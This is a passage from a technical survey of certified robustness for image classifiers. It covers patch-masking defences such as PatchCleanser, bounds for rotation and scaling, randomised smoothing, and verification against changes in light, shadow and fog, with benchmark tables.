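The system classifies the image once under each mask. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and classifies the image again with that mask plus each of the other masks. If all of these two-mask predictions match the prediction from the first mask alone, the system returns that label. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority label.

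To certify an image, one runs the classifier on the clean version with each mask applied alone and with each pair of masks applied together. The certificate holds if every prediction matches the true label. With 36 masks, this takes 666 predictions, 36 for the single masks and 630 for the pairs.

In a smaller case with nine masks, suppose that the clean image of a stop sign passes all 45 checks (9 single masks and 36 pairs). An attacker adds a patch that lies completely under mask 5. The other eight masks leave some of the patch visible, and it is strong enough to change all eight predictions to "speed limit". Only mask 5 gives "stop". The system then adds each of the other masks to mask 5. Mask 5 already hides the patch, so these two-mask images are identical to the ones from the clean image. All eight predictions are therefore "stop", and the system returns that label.

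If the patch is weaker and changes the prediction only under masks 2 and 3, the majority is "stop", by seven to two, and the system tests the two minority predictions. Adding mask 5 to mask 2 hides the patch and changes the prediction from "speed limit" to "stop", so mask 2 fails the test. Mask 3 fails in the same way, so the system returns the majority label.

The general proof follows the same steps. Some mask M hides the whole patch, so M gives the true label, both alone and together with any other mask. A mask that gives a wrong label can never pass the second round, because adding M restores the true label. If the majority label is true, no minority prediction can replace it. If the majority label is wrong, M is in the minority and passes the second round, so its true label replaces the wrong one. If all the one-mask predictions agree, they match M's prediction, which is the true label.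 The proof does not depend on the patch's contents or on how the network works.

### Certified accuracy

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these methods on standard image collections, including ImageNet, which has photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. The table combines some of its figures with those of Saxena and colleagues for German traffic signs. All figures are percentages, and accuracy on clean images is measured with the defence in place. The first five PatchCleanser rows use a vision transformer, a modern network design.

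| Method | Images | Patch area | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | CIFAR-10 | 2.4 | 83.9 | 56.2 |
| Voting | ImageNet | 2 | 44.4 | 14.0 |
| PatchCleanser | CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 99.0 | 94.3 |
| PatchCleanser | CIFAR-10 | 2.4 | 98.7 | 89.1 |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 1 | 84.1 | 66.4 |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2 | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 3 | 83.8 | 59.0 |
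| PatchCleanser, ordinary training | Traffic signs | 2.4 | 96.1 | 4.8 |
| PatchCleanser, training with masks | Traffic signs | 2.4 | 93.7 | 60.0 |

Masking does far better than voting, and the choice of network explains only part of the difference. With an older network design, PatchCleanser still certifies 53.0% of ImageNet images for a 2% patch. It also loses very little accuracy on clean images compared with the same transformer without any defence, which reaches 84.8% on ImageNet and 99.0% on CIFAR-10.

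A certificate for a patch can be easier to obtain than one for a small norm ball. On CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser certifies 89.1% of images against patches that can change a pixel from black to white. The best-documented network in the 2026 verification competition had a certified accuracy of 66% for changes of 2/255. The comparison isn't quite fair, because PatchCleanser can use a large network pretrained on ImageNet, while bound propagation limits the competition to smaller ones. But it does show that the size of a change in pixel norms is a poor predictor of how hard it is to certify against. A patch leaves most of the image unchanged, and a defence can use that part to classify the image correctly.

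Lyu and colleagues report higher figures for their own method, CertMask: 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch and 96.4% on CIFAR-10 for a 2.4% patch. These would be the best results in their comparison, and CertMask needs only one round of masking. Each patch position lies under exactly k masks, and when the predictions disagree, the system returns any label that appears exactly k times. This rule seems to have a gap. If k is 6 and a patch changes exactly six predictions from "stop" to "speed limit" while the rest stay at "stop", the rule returns "speed limit". PatchCleanser needs its second round of masking to handle this situation. The four theorems in the main text of *CertMask* concern how many masks cover each position and do not rule this case out. Unless another part of the argument does, the figures do not establish certified accuracy in the usual sense.

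Traffic signs were much harder than the general collections. Saxena and colleagues got a certified accuracy of 4.8% when they combined PatchCleanser with an ordinarily trained network, and only 1.7% with a smaller network. They traced the problem to the symbol in the middle of the sign. With the smaller network, the error rate was about 3% for a mask near the border, but 50 to 59% for each of the four central masks. The smaller network certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test, because a 30 sign looks just like an 80 sign when a mask hides the digits.

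To fix this, they trained the network on images with two of the defence's own masks already applied, often near the centre. This raised certified accuracy to 60.0% for the larger network and 53.5% for the smaller one, and the proof stays valid because the defence does not change. They also computed real patches against each network, without the defence in place. The larger network with mask training and the defence labelled 85.7% of the patched images correctly. With ordinary training, the defence lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6%.

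These early results come from 2,000 test images, one training run for each network and digital patches only. Two masks can hide nearly all of the number on a speed-limit sign, so a network trained on masked signs has to learn to tell a 30 from an 80 using the remaining fragments of the digits or something else in the photograph, such as the surroundings. If it relies on the surroundings, the certificates on the test images are still valid, but certified accuracy could fall on new roads.

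Object detectors need a different output condition, because an attacker may want the detector to miss an object. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes ObjectSeeker, which applies masks to the image before running an ordinary detector and certifies that it will still find a particular object under any permitted patch. According to the survey, ObjectSeeker improved on earlier certified results by 10 to 40 percentage points, while performance on clean images fell by about one point. The certificate covers only hiding attacks. Defending against the posters of Ma and colleagues requires the reverse guarantee, that no patch can make a sign appear where there is none. A masking defence that accepts every detection from any masked image would make such false signs easier to produce, since most masks leave the poster visible.

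### Images that already carry a patch

The certified accuracies above come from clean images with known labels. On the road, an image may already contain a sticker, and a norm-ball certificate can then hold for the wrong label. A patch certificate can avoid this error. If a stickered image differs from the clean one only inside a permitted region, then the clean image is in the stickered image's perturbation set. A certificate for the stickered image therefore guarantees that the clean image gets the same label.

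Zhou and colleagues prove that PatchCleanser cannot issue that certificate when a patch has changed the network's prediction for an image that would otherwise have been certified. Without a known label, the natural check is whether all the masked predictions agree with the network's prediction for the unmasked image. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, which disagrees with the unmasked prediction, so the check fails. The system still returns the correct label, but without a certificate.

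MRCert uses up to four masks at once and treats clean and patched images differently. For patches 16 pixels wide on ImageNet, 35.1% of images still receive a correct label and a certificate after an attacker adds a patch, whereas a leading earlier method cannot certify any. That is well below PatchCleanser's figures for clean images, but those figures measure an easier task. MRCert assumes that every incoming image is either clean or a clean image with a permitted patch.

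### From the specification to the street

The stickers used by Eykholt and colleagues do not fit the standard patch specification, because they were several separate pieces and a single square containing them all would cover much of the sign. Certificates for more than one patch are possible, but the computation they require grows quickly with the number of patches. According to Zhou and colleagues, a PatchCleanser-style defence against two patches has to check combinations of four masks. With 36 masks, that means 66,711 predictions for each image, instead of 666 for one patch. Four 9×9 masks can also hide almost a third of a 32×32 image, so many fewer images would be certified.

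The size limit is also strict in physical terms. A stop sign is about 76 centimetres wide, so if it fills a 32-pixel image, a 5-pixel patch corresponds to a sticker 12 centimetres wide. But real stickers do not line up with the pixel grid. A sticker 5 pixels wide will usually touch six columns, partly covering those at the edges, which violates the condition that nothing outside the region changes. The certificate is therefore guaranteed to cover only stickers up to 4 pixels wide, or about 9.5 centimetres, and lens blur reduces this further. A defender could use larger masks to allow for larger stickers, but PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls by about seven points as the patch grows from 1% to 3% of the image. Lyu and colleagues found that it drops almost to zero for patches 130 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image.

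A sticker grows in the camera image as the car approaches, but stays about the same size if the sign is cropped and resized to 32 pixels for a classifier. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 12-centimetre sticker is 4 pixels wide in the camera image at 30 metres, 12 pixels at 10 metres and 24 pixels at 5 metres. For a detector that works on the whole image, a limit of 5 pixels would not cover the sticker at distances under 24 metres. The detector's masks would have to be large enough for the closest view, but a mask for a 24-pixel patch could hide most of the sign at 30 metres, where the sign is only 25 pixels wide. A more sensible specification would limit the sticker's size in centimetres and calculate its size in pixels from the distance, but the car would then need a trustworthy estimate of the distance.

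How hard a patch is to mask depends on its shape as well as its area. A strip 25 pixels long and 1 pixel wide has the same area as a 5×5 square, but a square mask would have to be at least 25 pixels wide to cover it in every position. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) attacked four traffic-sign networks with patches that follow the edge of the sign. A square mask that covers such a patch also covers the whole sign, leaving nothing to classify. Ring-shaped masks could help, provided the specification lists that shape in advance.

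A certificate covers one image, but a car records many as it approaches a sign. The memory that Wang and colleagues discovered can therefore help the defender. If a car stores the signs it detects, no permitted patch can hide a sign for the whole approach as long as the detector is certain to find it in at least one frame. The extra frames probably help less than one might expect, because they are so similar. If a certificate fails in one frame because the masks hide the symbol in the middle of the sign, it is likely to fail in the next frame too.

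For false signs, memory makes the requirement stricter. The certificate has to hold in every frame, since one false detection is enough. A sign that changes from "stop" to "speed limit" falls between these cases, and Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on which detection the car keeps. If a later label replaces an earlier one, the result for a speed limit depends on the frames closest to the sign. If the car keeps the first label, the result depends on the most distant frames, where the sign covers the fewest pixels.

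## Rotation, shift and scaling of the image

A sticker changes one region of an image and leaves the rest alone. Rotation moves nearly everything, but a single number describes it. Take the specification that a network must keep its label when the image turns by up to 5 degrees in either direction. (ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on formal methods for assessing neural networks, uses the same angle in an example.) Its perturbation set is

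S(x) = { g(θ) : −5° ≤ θ ≤ 5° }

where g(θ) is the image x after a rotation by θ. With only one free parameter, this set is a curve through the space of images. The curve still leads far away from x in pixel norms. Content 100 pixels from the centre moves 100 × 5π/180, or about 8.7 pixels, which is enough to replace most of the pixel values in a detailed picture.

Rotation, shift and scaling have so few parameters that a computer can test many values of each, for example by running the network on the image rotated to 10,000 angles. This is a good test, but it doesn't prove robustness, because the label could still change at an angle between two of those tested. A computer can check every shift by whole pixels, since there are finitely many. For continuous changes, a proof needs bounds on the pixel values over the whole parameter range.

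### From an angle to a pixel value

Software computes a rotated image backwards. If it moved each original pixel to its new place, the pixels would land between grid positions and leave gaps. It therefore goes through the pixels of the new image, works out where the content of each one came from, and reads off the value there. For a pixel at (i, j), measured from the image centre, a rotation by θ gives the source position

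a = i cos θ + j sin θ

b = −i sin θ + j cos θ

This step, the inverse transform or pull-back, is the only part that differs between geometric transformations. The source of pixel (i, j) is (i − v₁, j − v₂) for a shift by (v₁, v₂), (i/λ, j/λ) for scaling by a factor λ, and (i − mj, j) for a shear (a slant of the image) by a factor m.

The source position usually falls between pixels, so the software interpolates:

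value = Σ p(k, l) · max(0, 1 − |a − k|) · max(0, 1 − |b − l|)

Here p(k, l) is the original value at (k, l), and at most four terms of the sum are nonzero. For a rotation of 5 degrees, the pixel 100 places to the right of the centre has its source point at (99.62, −8.72). Its new value is the sum of 44% of the original value at (100, −9), 27% of that at (99, −9), 18% of that at (100, −8) and 11% of that at (99, −8).

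As the angle changes, the source moves along an arc across the grid. The pixel's value changes smoothly while the source stays within one grid cell, but the slope jumps when the source enters the next cell, because two new pixels replace two of the four in the sum. The source of this pixel crosses 17 rows of the grid between −5 and 5 degrees, so a graph of the pixel's value against the angle can have 17 kinks. If the arc passes over stripes or lettering, the graph also rises and falls several times. Each pixel has a different graph.

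### Intervals and lines

The simplest bound is an interval for each pixel, from its lowest to its highest value over the range of angles. Together the intervals form a box, which any verifier accepts as input. But, as with the two brightening pixels in the opening section, the box lets the pixels vary independently, even though they all depend on the same angle.

DeepG, a method that Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, keeps the angle in the bounds. It gives each pixel a line below its graph and a line above it:

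wθ + c ≤ value(θ) ≤ w′θ + c′

The verifier then keeps θ as a variable through the network, so effects that cancel between pixels can also cancel in the bounds. For example, if two pixels brighten linearly with θ at the same rate, their linear bounds are exact and the contrast between the pixels stays fixed.

A line that lies below a graph at a few sampled angles is easy to find, but the graph may dip under it between the samples. DeepG therefore computes an upper bound on how far the graph can dip below the line and lowers the line by that amount. The lowered line is a sound bound, meaning that it holds at every angle in the range.

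A straight line fits badly when a pixel's value falls and then rises again, so Batten and colleagues use several lines on each side. Their lower bound is the highest of the lower lines at each angle, and their upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines. The region between the bounds is still convex, so verifiers that accept linear constraints can use it.

### The piecewise-linear method on one pixel

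In this example, the specification allows rotations of up to 2 degrees either way. A pixel 57 places to the right of the centre takes its value from a source point that moves almost exactly one pixel per degree. The pixel lies on a dark horizontal line and has the value 0.2. The pixels one row above and below it have the value 0.4, and those two rows away have 0.9. If we ignore the slight curve of the arc, rotation gives the pixel the value 0.9 at −2°, 0.4 at −1°, 0.2 at 0°, 0.4 at 1° and 0.9 at 2°, and the value changes linearly between these angles.

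The method computes the value at several sampled angles. Suppose these are −2°, −0.5°, 0.5° and 2°, and the values are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9.

The method divides the range of angles at 0° and fits one line to each half. Each line must lie as close as possible to the samples in its own half without exceeding any sample in either half. The fitted lines are 0.1 − 0.4θ on the left and 0.1 + 0.4θ on the right, and their maximum at each angle is 0.1 + 0.4|θ|.

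**Bound the worst violation.** The samples missed the kinks at −1° and 1°, where this bound equals 0.5 and the true value is only 0.4. Let f(θ) be the bound minus the true value, so that a positive f is a violation. To limit f between the angles it has tried, the method uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast f can change. The bound has a slope of 0.4 and the pixel value a slope of at most 0.5, so L = 0.9 per degree is safe. On an interval of width w with midpoint m,

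f(θ) ≤ f(m) + L · w/2

For the interval from 0° to 2°, f(1°) is 0.1, so the worst violation is between 0.1 and 1.0. Halving the interval lowers the upper limit to 0.45 for 0° to 1° and 0.5 for 1° to 2°. The method keeps halving and discards every interval whose upper limit is below 0.1, since the worst violation cannot be there. It stops when the remaining upper limits are within a chosen tolerance ε of the largest violation found. With ε = 0.01, the worst violation is between 0.10 and 0.11. The other half of the range gives the same result by symmetry.

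**Shift.** The method lowers the bound by 0.11, to 0.4|θ| − 0.01, which is below the pixel's value at every angle. Lowering it by 0.10, the largest violation found, would be enough here, but in general the true maximum can be up to ε larger. Batten and colleagues' printed algorithm returns only the largest violation found, so a sound implementation has to add ε.

A single line through the same samples would be flat at 0.3, and at 0.19 after the shift. Its average distance below the true value is 0.285, compared with 0.085 for the two lines. A second line would not tighten the upper bound here, because the bound must reach 0.9 at both ends, and a convex region that includes those two points also includes the straight line between them.

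The advantage of two lines over one therefore depends on the shape of the graph. Batten and colleagues measured the area between the bounds on real images, with two lines on each side. For rotation, the relative reduction in area compared with single lines kept growing up to 15 degrees. For scaling, it peaked at a magnification of 1.25 and then declined, as the graphs came to have more kinks than two lines can fit closely.

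### Certified accuracy and running time

Batten and colleagues compared the two kinds of bound on 50 images from MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel greyscale handwritten digits. For a network with two convolutional layers and rotations of up to 10 degrees, the verifier certified 20% of the images with single lines and 48% with piecewise lines. Piecewise lines also reduced the average time from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds per image, because the verifier needs less work to prove robustness when the bounds are tighter. For a network with six fully connected layers and rotations of up to 15 degrees, the verifier certified no images with single lines and 2% with piecewise lines.

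In the same experiment, some counterexamples were artifacts of the outer approximation. On a two-layer network under a small shear, single lines led to a counterexample for 80% of the images, but piecewise lines certified 26%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least three of the 50 images had a "counterexample" that no actual shear produces.

Sometimes nearly all of the improvement comes from a more exact verifier rather than from better bounds. DeepG had certified 54.2% of CIFAR-10 images under a rotation of 2 degrees combined with a shear of 2%. Batten and colleagues reached 65.0% with single lines and a more exact verifier, and 66.0% with piecewise lines.

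The newest results suggest that speed matters more than either, at least for one parameter. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) rebuilt DeepG for graphics processors as Super-DeepG. DeepG calls a solver to fit each line. Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimal line always touches at least one sample, so Super-DeepG can try the samples in turn, for all pixels at once. It also checks for violations on a fixed grid of angles, which is easier to run in parallel than repeated halving.

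The table gives some of their results for rotation. FGV is a fast tool by Yang and colleagues that uses intervals. TinyImageNet is a collection of 64×64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. Accuracies are percentages.

| Tool | Images | Network layers | Rotation | Accuracy without rotation | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | MNIST | 4 | ±30° | 98 | 98 | 211 |
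| Super-DeepG | MNIST | 4 | ±30° | 98 | 98 | 0.4 |
| DeepG | CIFAR-10 | 5 | ±10° | 74 | 65 | 2,390 |
| Super-DeepG | CIFAR-10 | 5 | ±10° | 74 | 65 | 1.9 |
| FGV | CIFAR-10 | 5 | ±10° | 74 | 23 | 44 |
| FGV, network trained for it | CIFAR-10 | 5 | ±10° | 80.5 | 63.2 | 1.0 |
| Super-DeepG, same network | CIFAR-10 | 5 | ±10° | 80.5 | 63.1 | 1.0 |
| Super-DeepG | TinyImageNet | not given | ±5° | 59 | 18 | 3.7 |

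Part of the speed-up over DeepG comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Most rows use only 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little, but the drop in certification rate as images get larger is too big to be chance. Super-DeepG certified every correctly classified image on MNIST, but fewer than a third of them on TinyImageNet, even with a sixth of the rotation. FGV reached 10% on the TinyImageNet network before it ran out of memory.

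All of these tools divide the range into pieces and certify each one separately. FGV relies on this most heavily. To certify the 23% in the table, it cut 20 degrees into a million pieces, and using ten million brought no improvement. As the pieces get smaller, the box for each one shrinks towards a single image, so the certified share should approach the network's ordinary accuracy. The plateau is therefore probably due to looseness in the tool rather than a limit of intervals in general. The network trained for FGV does much better, so a developer who controls the training can make do with bounds that take little compute.

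Batten and colleagues advised against dividing the range because every piece needs another run of the verifier. With pieces of 6 degrees on MNIST, their method beats Super-DeepG by 91% to 86%. But with pieces of 1 degree, Super-DeepG reaches 98% and takes 0.4 seconds per image, compared with the 28 seconds that Batten and colleagues reported on their own hardware. Dividing the range this finely works because rotation has a single parameter. For shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, Cohen and colleagues needed 100 pieces, which took 1.3 seconds. A specification that combines rotation, two directions of shift and scaling, with 20 pieces for each, would need 160,000 pieces. Tighter bounds on wide pieces may then be worth the extra computation.

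Certification doesn't help if the network misclassifies rotated images. Rowe and colleagues tested an MNIST network from earlier work on L∞ robustness, and it classified only 0.6% of the digits correctly under their rotation-and-shift attack, so almost none of the digits could be certified.

### Smoothing over shifts

Randomised smoothing can handle much larger networks, because it needs only their outputs. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applies it to transformations by classifying many randomly transformed copies of the image instead of noisy ones.

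This is easiest for shifts, because they add up. A shift by 3 pixels followed by a shift by 4 is the same as a shift by 7. Suppose that the random shifts are normally distributed with standard deviation σ in each direction. If an attacker has already shifted the image by d pixels, the copies follow the same distribution, centred d pixels away. The majority label cannot change as long as

d < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

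Here p₁ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the copies, p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 30 pixels, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the certificate covers shifts of up to 70 pixels.

Li and colleagues certified 50.0% of ImageNet photographs, which are 224 pixels wide, against shifts of up to 100 pixels. They fill the strip that a shift leaves empty with a mirror image of the neighbouring content, and the figure depends on this choice. With black filling, a shift destroys content at the opposite edge, so two successive shifts no longer equal one combined shift and the proof fails. When a camera turns slightly, new parts of the scene come into view, not a mirror image or black pixels.

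*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) certifies robustness to the same class of transformations in another way. It computes numerically how fast the smoothed score of a label could change as the transformation grows, assuming the worst possible network. If the score stays above one half along the whole path from no transformation to the largest one, a single check at the end of the path certifies every transformation on it. For shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction on ImageNet, the paper reports a certified accuracy of 49%, compared with 28% for its own run of TSS. Certifying 500 images took about 1,450 seconds, with 1,000 shifted copies of each.

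This does not establish that the newer method is better. Even the largest of these shifts, 56 pixels both sideways and vertically, moves the image by only 79 pixels, so the 50.0% that Li and colleagues reported covers a larger perturbation set. They also used a different network and up to 100,000 copies, which allow a more precise estimate of p₁.

### Smoothing and interpolation error

Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly blurrier result than rotating it once by 30 degrees, because the software interpolates twice. The difference is hard to see, but the argument for shifts requires the two images to be identical. Scaling has the same problem, so *General Lipschitz* covers neither transformation.

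Li and colleagues get round this by returning to random noise on the pixels. They rotate the image to a series of angles and smooth the classifier with noise at each one. Ordinary randomised smoothing then gives a radius R within which the label cannot change, measured in L2. If every rotated image lies within R of one of the sampled images, the certificate covers the whole range:

max over θ of ( min over i of ‖g(θ) − g(θᵢ)‖₂ ) < R

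Small norm balls are useful here when chained along the curve of rotated images. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and the same shares as before, R is 1.16.

The left-hand side of the inequality is the interpolation error, which needs its own sound bound. Li and colleagues compute one with two levels of sampling. They run the network only at the coarse angles, on up to 10,000 noisy copies for each. They then compare rotated images at many finer angles in between, which takes little compute because it doesn't involve the network. A Lipschitz constant bounds the error between the finer angles. One CIFAR-10 setting uses 556 coarse angles and 200 finer ones between each pair. With a single level, the network would have to process noisy copies at over 100,000 angles for the same precision.

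The method also sets every pixel outside the largest centred circle to black, because the corners of a rotated image have no corresponding pixels in the original. The table shows certified accuracies on 500 images from each dataset.

| Images | Change | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation ±50° | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±10° | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±30° | 63.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling ±30% | 58.8 |
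| ImageNet | Rotation ±30° | 30.4 |
| ImageNet | Scaling ±30% | 26.4 |

These certificates cover wider ranges and larger images than the deterministic ones. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, DeepG certified only 10.6% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 30 degrees, but they stopped it after 1,000 seconds per image. That limit matters much less for Super-DeepG.

Certification with TSS usually takes under 200 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and between 200 and 2,000 seconds for an ImageNet image. It also lowers accuracy on unrotated ImageNet images, from 74.4% for an ordinary network to 46.2% for the smoothed one. When Li and colleagues searched for harmful rotations of up to 30 degrees, the two networks performed almost equally, classifying 37.0% and 37.8% of images correctly. For 30.4% of the images, smoothing also guaranteed that no rotation in that range would cause a misclassification.

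That guarantee is statistical, and Li and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance of error for each image, which would permit up to 108 false certificates in an hour of video at 30 frames per second. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on deterministic certificates, argues that even rates below 0.1% rule the technique out for security-critical uses. That standard seems too strict as a general rule, since other parts of a vehicle also fail at some small rate. A stricter error level is possible, but it requires more copies, and each certificate already takes thousands of runs of the network.

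### Flat images and solid objects

The certificates above each cover a single transformation of the whole image. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) covers several transformations acting on several objects in the same image, such as one object rotating while another shifts.

Each object is still a flat picture. Rotating an image in its own plane reproduces the effect of a camera rolling about its line of sight or a sign hanging crooked. Scaling it reproduces a straight approach to a flat surface that faces the camera. Rotating, shifting or scaling an image can't reproduce most other movements. When the camera moves sideways, for instance, near points shift further than distant ones, so no single shift of the image matches the new view.

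When a camera moves around a solid object such as a parked car, parts of the object come into view that were not in the original photograph, and rearranging the photograph's pixels cannot produce them. A certificate for image rotations of up to 5 degrees therefore does not cover a camera that moves 5 degrees around the car. A change of viewpoint on a flat surface only rearranges what is already visible, and Durand and colleagues extend this kind of bound to that case.

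## Changes of light, exposure and blur

When a cloud covers the sun or a camera shortens its exposure, the content of the image stays in place and only the pixel values change. The simplest model of such a photometric change is the one from the opening section, with a gain α, an offset β and clipping:

x′ = clip(αx + β)

This perturbation set has two parameters, regardless of image size. A verifier can search them directly if a layer is added before the network that takes α and β as inputs and computes αxᵢ + β for every pixel i. This is a weighted sum in which the fixed image values serve as weights. Clipping needs only two ReLUs, since clip(t) = max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1). *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) describes such layers for brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness.

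Suppose α lies between 0.8 and 1.2, β is 0, and a sign has letters of value 0.6 on a background of 0.5. The gain scales both, so the letters stay brighter than the background by 0.08 to 0.12. The smallest box around this set lets each pixel brighten or darken independently. It therefore contains an image in which the letters, at 0.48, are darker than the background, at 0.6, and others in which half of a letter matches the background. A network that uses contrast to recognize the letters could be robust to every gain in the range and still not be robust over the whole box.

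The extra layer helps only if the verifier tracks α. Plain interval arithmetic turns the layer's output back into the same box. In this example, dividing the range of α into three equal pieces is enough, because within each piece the letters' lowest value exceeds the background's highest. A verifier that uses linear bounds in α does not need to divide the range.

Specifications that combine changes of light with other changes may need boxes again. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) allows handwritten digits to rotate by up to 2 degrees while contrast varies by 10% and brightness by 1%. It divides the rotation into pieces and puts a box around each one. More pieces led to more certificates, and reusing parts of one proof for the next made verification 1.6 to 2.9 times faster.

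### Contrast, gamma and shadows

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model an increase in contrast as

x′ = clip((x − 0.5ε) / (1 − ε))

which makes bright values brighter and dark values darker. They only tested this change and reserved formal verification for fog. The division by 1 − ε looks awkward for a verifier, but if α = 1/(1 − ε), the formula becomes clip(0.5 + α(x − 0.5)). This is a gain of α with an offset of 0.5(1 − α), so the layer described above can encode it exactly.

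Gamma correction, x′ = x^γ, has one parameter but is not linear in it. As γ goes from 1 to 2, a pixel of value 0.5 falls to 0.25 along a curve slightly below the straight line between these points. At γ = 1.5, the true value is 0.354 and the line gives 0.375. A verifier can enclose the curve between that line and a tangent, as it does for rotation, but the bounds are much tighter here because the curve has no kinks.

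Smoothing over the parameters gives statistical certificates for much wider ranges. Korzh and colleagues report certified accuracies on ImageNet of 69% for brightness changes of up to 0.4 in either direction, 68% for contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4 and 66% for γ from 1 to 2. As with shifts, the method requires two successive changes to equal one combined change, and clipping breaks this rule. With clipping, a pixel of value 0.8 that brightens by 0.4 and then darkens by 0.4 ends at 0.6 instead of 0.8. The brightness certificate therefore describes images whose pixel values may fall below 0 or above 1, which a camera cannot record.

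A cast shadow is a gain on one part of the image. If the specification fixes the shadow's outline, a single parameter g, the share of brightness that remains, describes the change. But the shadow's edge could lie anywhere. In an image 32 pixels wide, a vertical edge with the shadow to its left can fall within any of 32 columns. Each case needs two parameters, g for the columns in full shadow and a gain between g and 1 for the column that the shadow partly covers. Thirty-two small queries therefore cover every position of the edge exactly.

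A slanted edge adds an angle, and the values of the pixels along the edge are curved functions of that angle. A shadow of any shape, such as a tree's, has 2^1,024 possible outlines in a 32×32 image, even if its edge follows the pixel grid. The obvious outer approximation gives every pixel its own gain between g and 1, but this is again a box and includes speckled images. Gradual changes of light are easier. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) lists bias fields, in which brightness varies smoothly across the image, among the changes that a layer before the network can encode.

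### Fog and dirt as mixtures of images

Paterson and colleagues model fog as a mixture of the image with one uniform colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

The air is clear at ε = 0, and only the fog colour remains at ε = 1. Grey or white fog is also a gain of 1 − ε and an offset of εC. A certificate for α from 0.8 to 1.2 and β from 0 to 0.2 therefore covers white fog up to a density of 0.2. Coloured fog needs a separate offset for each colour channel.

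They verified two small networks against fog on 30 German speed-limit signs. The networks' ordinary accuracies were 82% and 85%. For each sign, they looked for the lowest fog density that causes an error. The verifier found the same density as a simple search by testing, and its proof confirmed that no lower density causes an error. For the six signs they list figures for, these densities range from 0.225 to 0.830, while an L∞ change of 0.002 to 0.010 was enough to cause an error. White fog at a density of 0.225 changes a black pixel by more than a hundred times the smallest of those L∞ changes.

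The two measures can also rank networks differently. On one sign, the network that tolerated the smaller L∞ change (0.002 against 0.006) tolerated more fog (0.623 against 0.525). On another, the L∞ limits were equal, but one network tolerated twice as much fog as the other. However, tolerating fog does not always mean that a network recognises signs well. In tests on two larger networks, one speed limit was almost immune to fog because both networks gave that label to a picture of nothing but fog.

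Luo and colleagues generalise the idea of a mixture from two images to any number. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, start with the original image X₀ and altered versions X₁ to Xₙ, and take their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages:

S = { Σ aᵢXᵢ : every aᵢ ≥ 0, Σ aᵢ = 1 }

The altered versions can come from a simulator or from photographs, so nobody needs a formula for the change. The set has flat sides, which suits exact verifiers. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) notes that its verifier accepts any union of such sets.

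Luo and colleagues tested the method on a system that finds 23 points on a parked aircraft from an overhead photograph and calculates the aircraft's position and orientation. They required the orientation to stay within 10 degrees about each axis and the position to stay within similar fixed limits. The table shows the share of images they could verify, among those that met the requirement before being altered.

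| Change | Verified (%) | Verified with limits 1.5 times as wide (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast, up to 1% | 56.0 | 87.4 |
| Brightness, up to 2/255 | 56.0 | 88.5 |
| Four images with a vehicle or person away from the aircraft | 55.3 | 85.5 |
| Four images with a vehicle or person overlapping the aircraft | 28.0 | 50.4 |

Average times ranged from 23 to 223 seconds per image. A larger network with 12 million parameters reached about 94% with the wider limits, but only for 3×3-pixel squares of random values. The lighting changes in the table are tiny. A brightness change of 2/255 fits inside the smallest norm ball in common use, and a passing cloud changes brightness far more. Luo and colleagues suggest using the method for fog, motion blur and dust on the lens, but their experiments do not include these.

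The certificates also have a gap after the network, where the step from point positions to the aircraft's pose uses a linear approximation. Luo and colleagues checked this approximation by sampling and found that 99.9% of the sampled position errors kept the pose within the original limits, which is strong evidence but not a proof.

Mixtures of images represent some changes correctly but not others. The average of a picture with a car on the left and one with a car on the right shows two transparent cars, not a solid car in the middle. Luo and colleagues therefore exclude moving objects and changes of viewpoint. Similarly, mixing a clean image with one taken through a dirty lens covers every opacity of the same speck, but not the speck in another place. A water drop on the lens also bends light, which moves content within the image.

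The hull fails more subtly for fog, whose effect grows with distance. Suppose dense fog lets through 70% of the light from a sign at 10 metres and therefore 0.7⁵, or 17%, of the light from trees at 50 metres. Fog half as dense lets through 84% from the sign and 41% from the trees. A mixture of the clear and dense images that shows the sign correctly at 84% shows the trees at 55% instead of 41%, so the real image lies outside the hull. Adding images at intermediate densities reduces the error. The problem does not arise for a cropped sign, which is all at one distance.

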